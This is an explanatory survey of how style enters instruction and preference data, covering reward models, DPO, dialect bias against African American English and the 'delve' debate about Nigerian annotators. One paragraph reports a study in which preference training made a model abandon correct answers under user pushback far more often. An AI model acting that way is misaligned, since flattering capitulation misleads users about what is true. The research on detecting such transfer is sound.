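# Auditing Crowdsourced and Synthetic Instruction Data for Correlations Between Style and Content

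## How instruction data are made and where style enters

Instruction data are collections of prompts with example answers. Developers use them to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Most also use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". People write and label part of this material, and language models now produce much of the rest. Both sources leave stylistic patterns in the text. A pool of contractors may share a dialect or a preference for formal prose, and a model may habitually use bullet points. These patterns are part of surface style, which covers dialect, register (the level of formality), length, formatting, sentence pattern and stock phrases.

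When a stylistic habit correlates with a topic, or with the label "better", a model can learn that correlation along with what the data are meant to teach. Auditors look for and measure these correlations and, where possible, trace them to the people or models that introduced them.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that much later work adapts. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked four to nine model outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, so the rankings were noisy. The team acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its own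 contractors and researchers.

Instruction training still uses the same stages. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model trained on example answers and then on preference pairs, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists these two stages, plus reinforcement learning, as the usual parts of a modern recipe. Who writes the data has changed more. According to Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, model-written text has largely replaced human-written text for example answers, while leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

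Fine-tuning on example answers adjusts the model to make each answer more probable given its prompt. The training error usually excludes the prompt, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*. This objective does not separate an answer's content from its style.

A preference pair records which of two answers to a prompt was judged better. In Lambert's sample pair, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering, while the rejected one mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The chosen answer is both more precise and more formal, and the label does not record which difference mattered. Both answers in a pair may also be wrong, since "chosen" only means better than the alternative.

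A reward model turns such pairs into a score for any single answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give an answer a 50% predicted probability of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives it about 73%. Training widens the score gap between chosen and rejected answers wherever the current scores make the observed label unlikely. Because the prediction depends only on this gap, any difference between the two answers, even in their commas, can help the model predict the label, but features they share cannot.

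Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model can supply the score itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. (The full formula has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.) Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

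### Where style enters a preference dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) splits the making of a preference dataset into three steps: someone draws a prompt, a model or a person generates two answers, and a judge labels the pair.

Suppose a dataset takes its cooking prompts from a chat forum and its legal prompts from letters to an advice centre. The forum users write casually and the letter writers formally, so informal spelling in a prompt predicts its topic. This correlation is present before anyone writes a response.

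Next the company asks a large model and a small model for one answer each. The large model uses lists more often, so lists become correlated with the stronger source. This step also determines which style differences the data can contain. If both answers in every pair are prose, for example, no judge can express a view on lists. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose contributors had received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 different models, and its pairs differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and its pairs differ more in subject matter and are fairly similar in style.

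Style can also enter when annotators choose between answers. A contractor with a hundred pairs to finish may choose the answer that looks organised. Other groups of annotators may prefer different styles. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informal answers, while the annotators of PRISM and of HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, disfavour them.

In a synthetic pipeline, models can do all of this work. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models writing new prompts from a few seeds, answering them, judging the answers and filtering the result. Some pipelines skip the judging. For the reasoning version of the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The labels are set before the answers are written,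 so any consistent difference between the two models' answers correlates with the "chosen" label.

### Three associations, and what makes one spurious

The tenancy and cooking data could hold three different associations, and they do different damage.

Style can correlate with the preference label, as when answers formatted as lists win more often than answers in prose. Only preference data can teach this correlation, and a model that learns it will produce lists where nobody needs them. Style can also correlate with topic, as when legal answers are long and formal and cooking answers are short and chatty. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is enough to teach this, without labels. The style of the prompt can also correlate with the style of the answer. If casually worded prompts mostly come with brief, casual answers, a tenant who writes casually may get a less detailed reply about an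 eviction notice than one who writes like a solicitor, even though both asked the same thing.

An association of this kind is a spurious correlation when the associated feature helps predict the label or the answer but does not make the answer better for the person asking, even if it influenced the judge. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes such features in preference data as "attributes that predict labels without tracking response quality". *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea by dividing the features of an answer into causal ones, which carry its real usefulness, and spurious ones. It assumes that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged.

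That assumption is hard to reconcile with their own example of a spurious feature, annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers at equal quality, because those annotators' preferences do change with length. The definition works if "human preferences" means a considered judgement of usefulness, which the recorded label measures imperfectly.

### One count, three explanations

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 answer pairs, one answer in each pair contains a list and the other is prose. The answer with the list is chosen 650 times.

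| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a list | 650 | 350 |
| Answer in prose | 350 | 650 |

A reward model whose only input was whether an answer contained a list would score answers with lists about 0.62 points higher, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives 65% at that gap. This doesn't show whether lists deserve the higher score. The judges may simply like lists, lists may accompany better content, or the label may depend on which model wrote the answer, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. Each explanation could produce exactly the same 650. In the next table, "the edge" means better content in the first two rows and the larger model in the last.

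| Explanation | Pairs where the listed answer has the edge | List chosen in these | Pairs where the prose answer has the edge | List chosen in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges like lists | 500 | 450 | 500 | 200 |
| Lists accompany better content | 750 | 600 | 250 | 50 |
| Label follows the model | 650 | 650 | 350 | 0 |

If judges like lists, better content wins 90% of the time as a list and only 60% of the time as prose. If lists merely accompany better content, the better answer wins 80% of the time in either form, and formatting has no influence. If the label is assigned according to which model wrote the answer, no one has compared the texts. An engineer who knew only that lists had won 650 times, and threw out pairs until lists and prose won equally often, would remove a bias in the first case but would mostly discard good evidence about content in the second.

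What a model learns also differs. In a simplified linear version of DPO, Moya and colleagues derive the weight that training puts on a style feature from the average style difference between chosen and rejected answers and the correlation between style and quality. They show that this weight is nonzero in all but special cases. The numbers for "lists accompany better content" are one such case, and give lists a weight of exactly zero because content accounts for the whole imbalance. This holds only for a model that can detect content quality directly. A model that cannot will use lists as a proxy for quality and keep rewarding them when the content is poor.

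The choice of source model can transfer traits even when the preference pairs look harmless. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, a trait that isn't surface style but can be transferred in the same way. They searched the full preference dataset and found no open examples of this behaviour. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did it in about 12% of test conversations before preference training, and in 35% after DPO on pairs with Qwen3 32B as the chosen source and Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. When the model was trained with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%. The two runs used identical prompts and answers, so the difference between them came only from the direction of the labels.

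### When form is part of the answer

A recipe is better written as numbered steps than as one paragraph, because a cook has to keep finding their place while working. Sometimes the prompt explicitly requires a form. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. An answer that ignores that requirement has failed. The developer wants the model to learn the association between form and label in such pairs.

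Lambert goes further and argues that style is generally tied to information, so dismissing preference training as "just style transfer" misses much of its value. The book shows how the same model family explained reinforcement learning from human feedback before and after DPO. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one gives broadly similar information but uses numbered points and bold headings, and adds sections on applications and challenges. A student revising for an exam may well prefer the later answer, though someone who wanted a definition has more to read.

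A workable test of whether a stylistic feature is spurious is to keep the prompt and the content fixed, change the form, and ask whether the person who made the request is worse off. Someone who asked for a recipe is worse off without a list, but someone who asked a yes-or-no question or wanted a letter of condolence loses nothing without bullet points and probably gains. Whether a list is legitimate therefore depends on the request, and a single figure for a whole dataset hides this difference by averaging across both kinds of request.

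### Three ways to audit

The simplest audit counts features. A script records the length of each answer or whether it contains a list, and the researcher compares chosen with rejected answers, or one topic with another. Counting is easy, covers millions of examples and produces tables like the one with the 650, with the same ambiguity. Splitting the counts by source model or topic helps where the dataset records them.

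Counterfactual pairs address the ambiguity between style and content. Each pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single style feature. If a reward model scores the version with a list higher, better content cannot be the explanation. Such pairs are hard to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it also corrected typing errors that the instructions hadn't mentioned. They therefore rewrite each text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites, which have both had the same clean-up. They tested this on film reviews, adding typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. Comparing reviews that did and did not begin with a vowel made it look as if the reward model disliked opening vowels, and so did comparing originals with single rewrites.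 The double rewrite correctly put the effect near zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, which is less obviously true for a change like prose into lists than for typing errors. The result also describes the reward model rather than the data it was trained on, which is why *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports counts from training pairs alongside controlled rewrites.

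Both methods need someone to suspect the feature first. Automatic discovery starts from the texts, so it can find habits that no one thought to count. Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a few active features that people can name. They use it to find how paired answers differ, then test which differences predict the label after accounting for length. These results are also associations, and they say they cannot be sure that the features cause the judges' choices. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it is not causal.

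## African American English in toxicity labels and reward models

African American English is a group of related varieties of English spoken by many Black Americans and some people who are not Black. It has its own grammar and pronunciation. For instance, a writer may leave out "is" and ask "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Audits for bias against it began with toxicity datasets, in which crowdworkers mark short texts as offensive, abusive or harmless so that developers can train automatic moderators. For both toxicity labels and preference labels, someone reads a text, usually knowing nothing about its writer, and judges it quickly. The toxicity researchers also experimented on the annotators, which later work on reward models has not done.

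### Dialect and the label "offensive"

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Neither collection recorded dialect, so the team estimated it with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race. The classifier estimates the probability that a text is African American English.

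This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The label "hate speech" in the smaller collection had almost no correlation with dialect (−0.06). To test whether single words explained these results, the team dropped the tweets containing a given word, for each word in turn, and nearly all the correlations held. The exception was "hateful" in the larger collection, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after the team removed tweets containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

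These correlations are ambiguous, like a count of how often lists win. The annotators may have misread the dialect, or the dialect tweets in these samples may have been ruder. The collectors of the smaller dataset searched for tweets using 1,000 terms from an online hate speech database, which could have made its dialect tweets ruder. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and acknowledged that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms.

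They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger collection falsely flagged 26% and 4.5% as "abusive", respectively. Even if every label were right, the first classifier would misjudge harmless tweets in African American English about five times as often as those in white-aligned English.

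The classifiers showed the same pattern on new text. On a separate corpus of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The gap was narrower for tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race, at 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the pattern in all five, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

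### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers relabel 1,351 of the tweets to test whether annotators were misreading the dialect. Each group gave five labels per tweet. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect a program had detected and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. Everyone answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

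| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in all three groups, so their content cannot explain the drop. Information about the writer changed the labels. (The one change too small to distinguish from chance was in the "offensive to you" answers of the group that saw the dialect.)

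It is less clear how much of the drop came from the dialect information itself. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in African American English. That alone would probably lead workers to mark fewer such tweets as offensive. The team also noted that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The distinction may not matter much to someone running a labelling project, since guidelines can include both kinds of information. But it matters for explaining the bias, because the experiment doesn't separate annotators who failed to recognise the dialect from those who recognised it and disapproved.

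### Which annotators rate the dialect as toxic

About three quarters of those workers were white, so a more diverse pool might have labelled the tweets differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this with two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in African American English and contained no swearing. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Of these posts, 270 were in African American English, some of them vulgar. Participants also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, respect for tradition and the belief that there is one correct English.

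The associations were real but weak. Among the 641 raters, scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated at 0.09 with rating the dialect posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Nothing the team measured predicted how offensive those raters found the dialect posts. In the larger set of posts, conservative raters rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, and traditionalist raters rated them as more offensive. The racist-beliefs scale was a far better predictor for posts with anti-Black content, where it correlated at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to find those posts less offensive.

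The team expected white annotators to rate the dialect more harshly than Black annotators did, but found no detectable difference in either study. Black participants made up only 13% of the larger sample, roughly 80 people, so the team could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that a pool's racial make-up explains its labels. Recruiting annotators by race without considering their attitudes might not change the data much.

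The study includes a small pilot on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. For posts in African American English, its scores correlated more strongly (by 0.14) with the racism ratings of people who believe in one correct English than with those of people who don't. This is consistent with the model having learned one group's view from its training labels, but the team compared only outputs and could not see who had labelled the training data.

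### Translating a benchmark by rule

Preference data contain little African American English, so counts of how often dialect answers win would be very small. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) generated the missing text automatically from RewardBench, a public test for reward models in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. They used GPT-4o to remove items containing program code, which left 1,843 of the 2,985 items, because a dialect rule that altered a keyword could break the program and thereby lower its score.

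The translation first applies ten grammar rules from a tool called VALUE, which make changes such as dropping "is" or turning "isn't" into "ain't". It then applies ten spelling rules from another tool, PhonATe, to imitate pronunciation, so "the" may become "deh". The team translated the prompt and both answers but kept the original labels, assuming that translation would not change which answer people preferred. They then scored both versions of the benchmark with 17 public reward models of about 2 to 20 billion parameters, five of which were chat models trained with DPO.

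Rule-based translation is useful for audits because it turns an existing benchmark into thousands of counterfactual pairs with almost no work, and because anyone can repeat or criticise its explicit rules. Three speakers of the dialect had already judged VALUE's output on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and by majority vote every rule was right at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

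These figures are less reassuring for long texts. If each change has a 91.4% chance of being right and errors are independent, a text with ten changes has only about a 41% chance of being free of errors. The students also rated social media posts, where people do write in dialect, whereas RewardBench consists largely of a chatbot's formal explanations and refusals. In one translated refusal, "healthy ways to manage" became "healthy wase to manned". In another item, the correct answer to 45 divided by 9 became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." because the grammar rule removed the "is" between the two numbers.

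### Four points of accuracy

A reward model is correct on an item when it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The 17 models were correct on 70% to 89% of the original items. All 17 did worse after translation, by one to seven percentage points. The average drop was four points, or about 70 more mistakes in 1,843 items. Individual drops were statistically significant for 12 models.

This drop in accuracy is a comprehension problem, in which the models became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. A uniform penalty on the dialect would not explain it, because both answers in a translated item are in African American English. A reward model that took five points off every dialect answer would still rank them correctly.

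Mire and colleagues list some alarming examples. When a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234". After translation into African American English, it scored "1234" higher. That model's overall performance fell by only one point, one of the smallest drops and not statistically significant, so the example illustrates a mistake but doesn't show how common such mistakes are. On a division problem, a different model scored the wrong answer, "22.5", above a correct but garbled one, though a person might have hesitated there too.

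The team suggest that the loss is partly due to a shortage of dialect text in the training data. They ran samples of the public training sets through the 2016 dialect classifier, and for the 13 models whose data they could trace, the average score for African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08. Tweets written in the dialect scored 0.39. Some of this gap is due to genre, because the classifier was trained on tweets and gives 0.19 even to standard English rewrites of the tweets. The shortage is probably real, but nobody has tested whether adding dialect text would reverse the loss.

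### Standard and dialect versions of the same text

Mire and colleagues measured preference directly by comparing each answer's score in Standard American English with the score of its translation into African American English. They report the average gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where positive values mean higher scores for Standard American English. On the translated benchmark, all 17 models had positive values, ranging from 0.44 to 1.03, which are medium to large effects by the usual rules of thumb.

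They repeated the test on 2,365 pairs written by people. Most of these were tweets in African American English that someone had rewritten in standard English, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. This time six models favoured the standard version, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no significant preference. The table shows six of the 17 models.

| Reward model | Machine-translated answers | Human-written pairs |
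|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-reward | 0.61 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2B baseline | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Qwen1.5 has the weakest preference for standard English on translated text and the strongest on human-written text. SOLAR has almost the same value as Qwen1.5 on translated text, but it has the strongest preference for African American English on human-written text. If the models shared a general bias against the dialect, it should appear in both columns, and a model with a strong bias in one should tend to have a strong bias in the other.

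The most likely explanation is that translation errors cause much of the penalty on translated text. A reward model that has learned to give misspelled or broken sentences lower scores will give "wase to manned" a lower score regardless of how it scores African American English. The translation also ran in opposite directions in the two tests, with a program converting standard English into the dialect for the benchmark and a person converting tweets in the dialect into standard English for the human-written pairs. A reward model that had no preference between the two varieties but scored rewritten text slightly lower would favour standard English in the benchmark and the dialect in the human-written pairs, which is roughly the pattern for nine of the 17 models.

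One could check this with the double rewrite that Reber and colleagues used for typing errors, but VALUE and PhonATe translate in only one direction, so it would need another translator. A simpler control would be to add as many random misspellings to each answer as the dialect rules introduce and measure how far the score falls. Mire and colleagues report neither test.

The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test. They have no prompts, so the team scored each tweet as an answer to an empty message, which the reward models had rarely if ever been trained on. Tweets are also very different from chatbot answers, and a rewrite in standard English can lose the humour or warmth of the original, which may be what some models score highly. Mire and colleagues cite the missing prompts and the change of subject matter as reasons why the two results differ. In the human-written data, they also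 found that nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that the classifier rated as more strongly African American English. However, that finding compares different texts, so it mixes the effects of dialect and topic, a problem the paired comparison avoids. The audit lacks prompts and answers written by speakers of the dialect, and the team call for a dataset of them.

### Do reward models steer people toward standard English?

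In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the prompt and the answer separately. All 17 models scored the standard English answer higher, whether the prompt was in African American English (effects from 0.34 to 0.85) or standard English (effects from 0.39 to 0.96). They conclude that reward models encourage chatbots to steer conversations toward standard English.

The preference for the standard answer averaged about 0.62 after a standard prompt and 0.57 after a dialect prompt. The user's dialect therefore made almost no difference, and the models mostly repeated their preference for the original text over its machine translation. Every dialect answer in this test came from the same translation rules, so the doubts about translation quality apply here too. It is unknown whether a dialect prompt would do more to make a reward model accept a well-written dialect answer.

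*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six language models, rather than reward models, continue a text. After a passage in African American English, a continuation in standard English was still more predictable for all six models than one in the dialect. The results varied more when the models had to pick a continuation from a list. Phi-4 picked the standard version about 60% of the time, Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even.

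Whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect is a separate question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A preference for answers in standard English may therefore match what many of these users want. The stronger complaint, which rests on the accuracy results, is that users may get worse answers because of how they phrase their questions.

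### Holding the answer fixed

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) instead changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. The questions came from ReDial, a set of 1,200 reasoning problems written in both dialects, and each was paired with its correct answer. Yang scored these pairs with ten newer reward models from three developers, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. If a model's score depended only on content, it would be the same for both versions of a question.

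Five of the ten models gave the answer a higher score on average when the question was in standard English, and three when it was in African American English. The differences for the other two were small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over all the models, the direction depended on the task. Scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on programming problems, but higher for African American English by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning, with no reliable gap on mathematics. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

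One developer built two of the reward models on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the version without instruction tuning scored standard English 0.41 points higher than African American English, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored African American English 0.19 points higher. A fixed bias inherited from the underlying model would have the same direction in both.

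Yang also tested single words and word fragments, using each one as the whole answer to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the African American English texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens that occurred only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This was true for nine of the ten models, and the average difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result is evidence against the simple theory that reward models penalize dialect vocabulary in every context. It is only weak evidence that they favor the dialect, because a word like "Calculate" may score low simply for being an odd answer to the question.

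The test with whole questions also has a limitation. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would never correct a model that added a few points to every answer to a dialect question. The gaps Yang measured may partly be such offsets. These would matter to someone who compared scores across prompts, for example to filter a dataset by a minimum score. But they are weak evidence of how a reward model chooses between a dialect answer and a standard one, which Mire and colleagues had tested.

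### What remains of a uniform penalty

Reward models consistently penalise African American English only in chatbot answers that a rule-based program has translated into the dialect. On text written by people, more models favour the dialect than penalise it. On questions in the dialect, the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. Adding a fixed bonus for dialect answers would therefore correct some models and make others more biased.

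The loss of accuracy is better supported. It appeared in all 17 models and doesn't depend on a general preference for or against the dialect, though garbled translations probably inflate it. Yang provides some evidence that garbling isn't the only cause, using language models that solve the ReDial problems instead of scoring answers to them. All eight models in that test did worse on the dialect versions. With step-by-step reasoning, for instance, the larger of two OpenAI models fell from 91.1% to 88.0%. Yang then compared the effect of dialect with that of random typing errors, odd capitalisation and translation into other languages. Dialect lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points, and the other changes lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2. If strange-looking text were the only cause, the typing errors should have lowered accuracy at least as much as dialect did.

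### Whose labels?

None of this work shows that annotators' labels caused the gap in a particular reward model, or identifies which annotators were responsible. Sap and colleagues showed that toxicity labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but those labels were used to train toxicity classifiers, not reward models. Mire and colleagues and Yang measured existing reward models without training their own, so they could not test whether changing the labels would change the gap.

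A gap could also begin in several other places. A reward model usually starts out as a language model trained on far more standard English than dialect. Yang found that nine such models, before any preference training, already had more trouble predicting text in African American English, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.75 times less probable. The answers in a preference dataset could also contribute, since annotators can't judge dialect text that the dataset doesn't contain. The labels may also come from a language model, as in UltraFeedback, a dataset behind several of the 17 models, which was labelled by GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models rate tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, and that the bias grows when the models are shown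 both dialects together. Preference labelling also puts two texts together, although in most pairs both would be in standard English.

Researchers would need labels from different groups for the same items to trace a gap to annotators. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, collected such labels for toxicity. They recruited one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and one of people who belonged to neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments, and the team published all 382,500 ratings. They also trained a separate model on each pool's labels.

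The African American pool and the comparison pool were about equally likely to call a comment toxic. The African American raters were more likely to see threats and attacks on identity and slightly less likely to see insults, but these differences were small. On 12% of comments, the two pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, though with only five raters from each pool, some gaps of that size would arise by chance. The team chose comments by the groups they mentioned, not by dialect, so the results don't establish how these pools would judge African American English.

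The same design would work for reward models. Researchers would collect one set of answer pairs in both dialects, written by people who speak them, and have several known pools of annotators label every pair. They would then train an otherwise identical reward model on each pool's labels. If the dialect gap differed between models, the labels would be the cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the underlying language model or the answers. Existing preference datasets can't replace this experiment because developers seldom publish who did the labelling. The same lack of information affects the debate over Nigerian English and the word "delve".

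## Nigerian annotators, the word "delve" and Llama 2

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than people do. A popular explanation is that Nigerian annotators taught the model to use it. AI companies outsource much of their labelling to countries where wages are low and many people write excellent English. If "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigerian business writing, annotators there might prefer answers that contain it, and training on their preferences would make the model use it more often. These annotators would be rewarding their own variety of English, whereas the annotators behind the toxicity labels discussed above may have marked down a variety that was not theirs.

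The hypothesis dates from April 2024, after the investor Paul Graham posted on X about a cold email containing "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that Nigerians reacted angrily. Some of the replies collected in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) came from people who had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. The journalist Alex Hern then proposed the link with annotators in *The Guardian*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called it "a pretty solid theory". According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), some people treated a Nigerian origin as settled by the end of 2025, but they attributed it to Nigerian text on the web instead of annotators.

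### Is "delve" a Nigerian word?

Juzek and Ward (2024) documented the overuse in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They had GPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 scientific abstracts, and it used "delves" 183 times per million words. Human authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, had used it about 0.3 times. The word then became more common in PubMed, rising from 0.2 uses per million words in 2020 to 14 in early 2024, presumably because researchers were writing with chatbots. The overused words also differ between models. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but it used "underscores" 1,049 times, while GPT-3.5 used "underscores" 60 times.

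The evidence that "delve" is especially Nigerian is much weaker. Ugwuanyi searched a large corpus of online news for "delve into" and found it most often in Asian Englishes, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigerian and Ghanaian English were not near the top. Juzek and Ward checked their list of 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, which has comparable collections for many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. But most of those collections have only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" might occur only a handful of times in each.

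Hern's claim was about business English, which neither check isolates. The news corpus also includes articles published since 2023, some of which chatbots may have helped write. Still, Ugwuanyi's ranking counts against the Nigerian version of the hypothesis. It counts less against a broader version, in which annotators in several countries share a formal written English they learned at school.

### Finding the words that training promotes

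In their second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward asked whether human feedback promotes a word, leaving aside where the word comes from. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) with the instruct version, which has had instruction and preference training. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, each producing more than two million words.

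The team then labelled every word with its part of speech, grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves", and compared frequencies. The adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51 in the instruct model, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Of 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of chatbots, 28 were on the resulting list. The list also included some words by accident, such as "radar", which the instruct model repeated from a few abstracts about radar.

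This comparison shows what changed between the two releases, but several training stages separate them. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause and write that no other difference, including instruction tuning, is known to produce overuse. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. It tested open models saved after each stage of training and measured how far their one-word answers were from those of 105 other models. For the largest Olmo 3.1 model, fine-tuning on example answers cut this distance from 5.88 to 2.44 bits, while preference training and reinforcement learning together only cut it further to 2.15. One-word answers are very different from scientific abstracts, but in that test most of the convergence came before any preference labels were used. Annotators could still have caused some of it in other models, since they sometimes write the example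 answers too.

### Choosing between two abstracts

Juzek and Ward also tested directly whether people prefer text containing the promoted words. They asked Llama to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. After filtering for length, they removed every version that contained "delve" or another of the 21 best-known chatbot words, because readers might already recognise these. Each remaining version received a score, the sum over its words of

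$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{f_{\text{instruct}}-f_{\text{base}}}{f_{\text{base}}}\times 100$$

where f is a word's frequency in each model's continuations. A word whose frequency rose by 1,000% therefore adds one point. For each abstract they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high versions averaged 7.2 points and the low ones 1.7, at almost the same length.

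The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Pay averaged $15 an hour. Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they preferred. The researchers excluded almost half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The version with more promoted words won 52.4% of the time.

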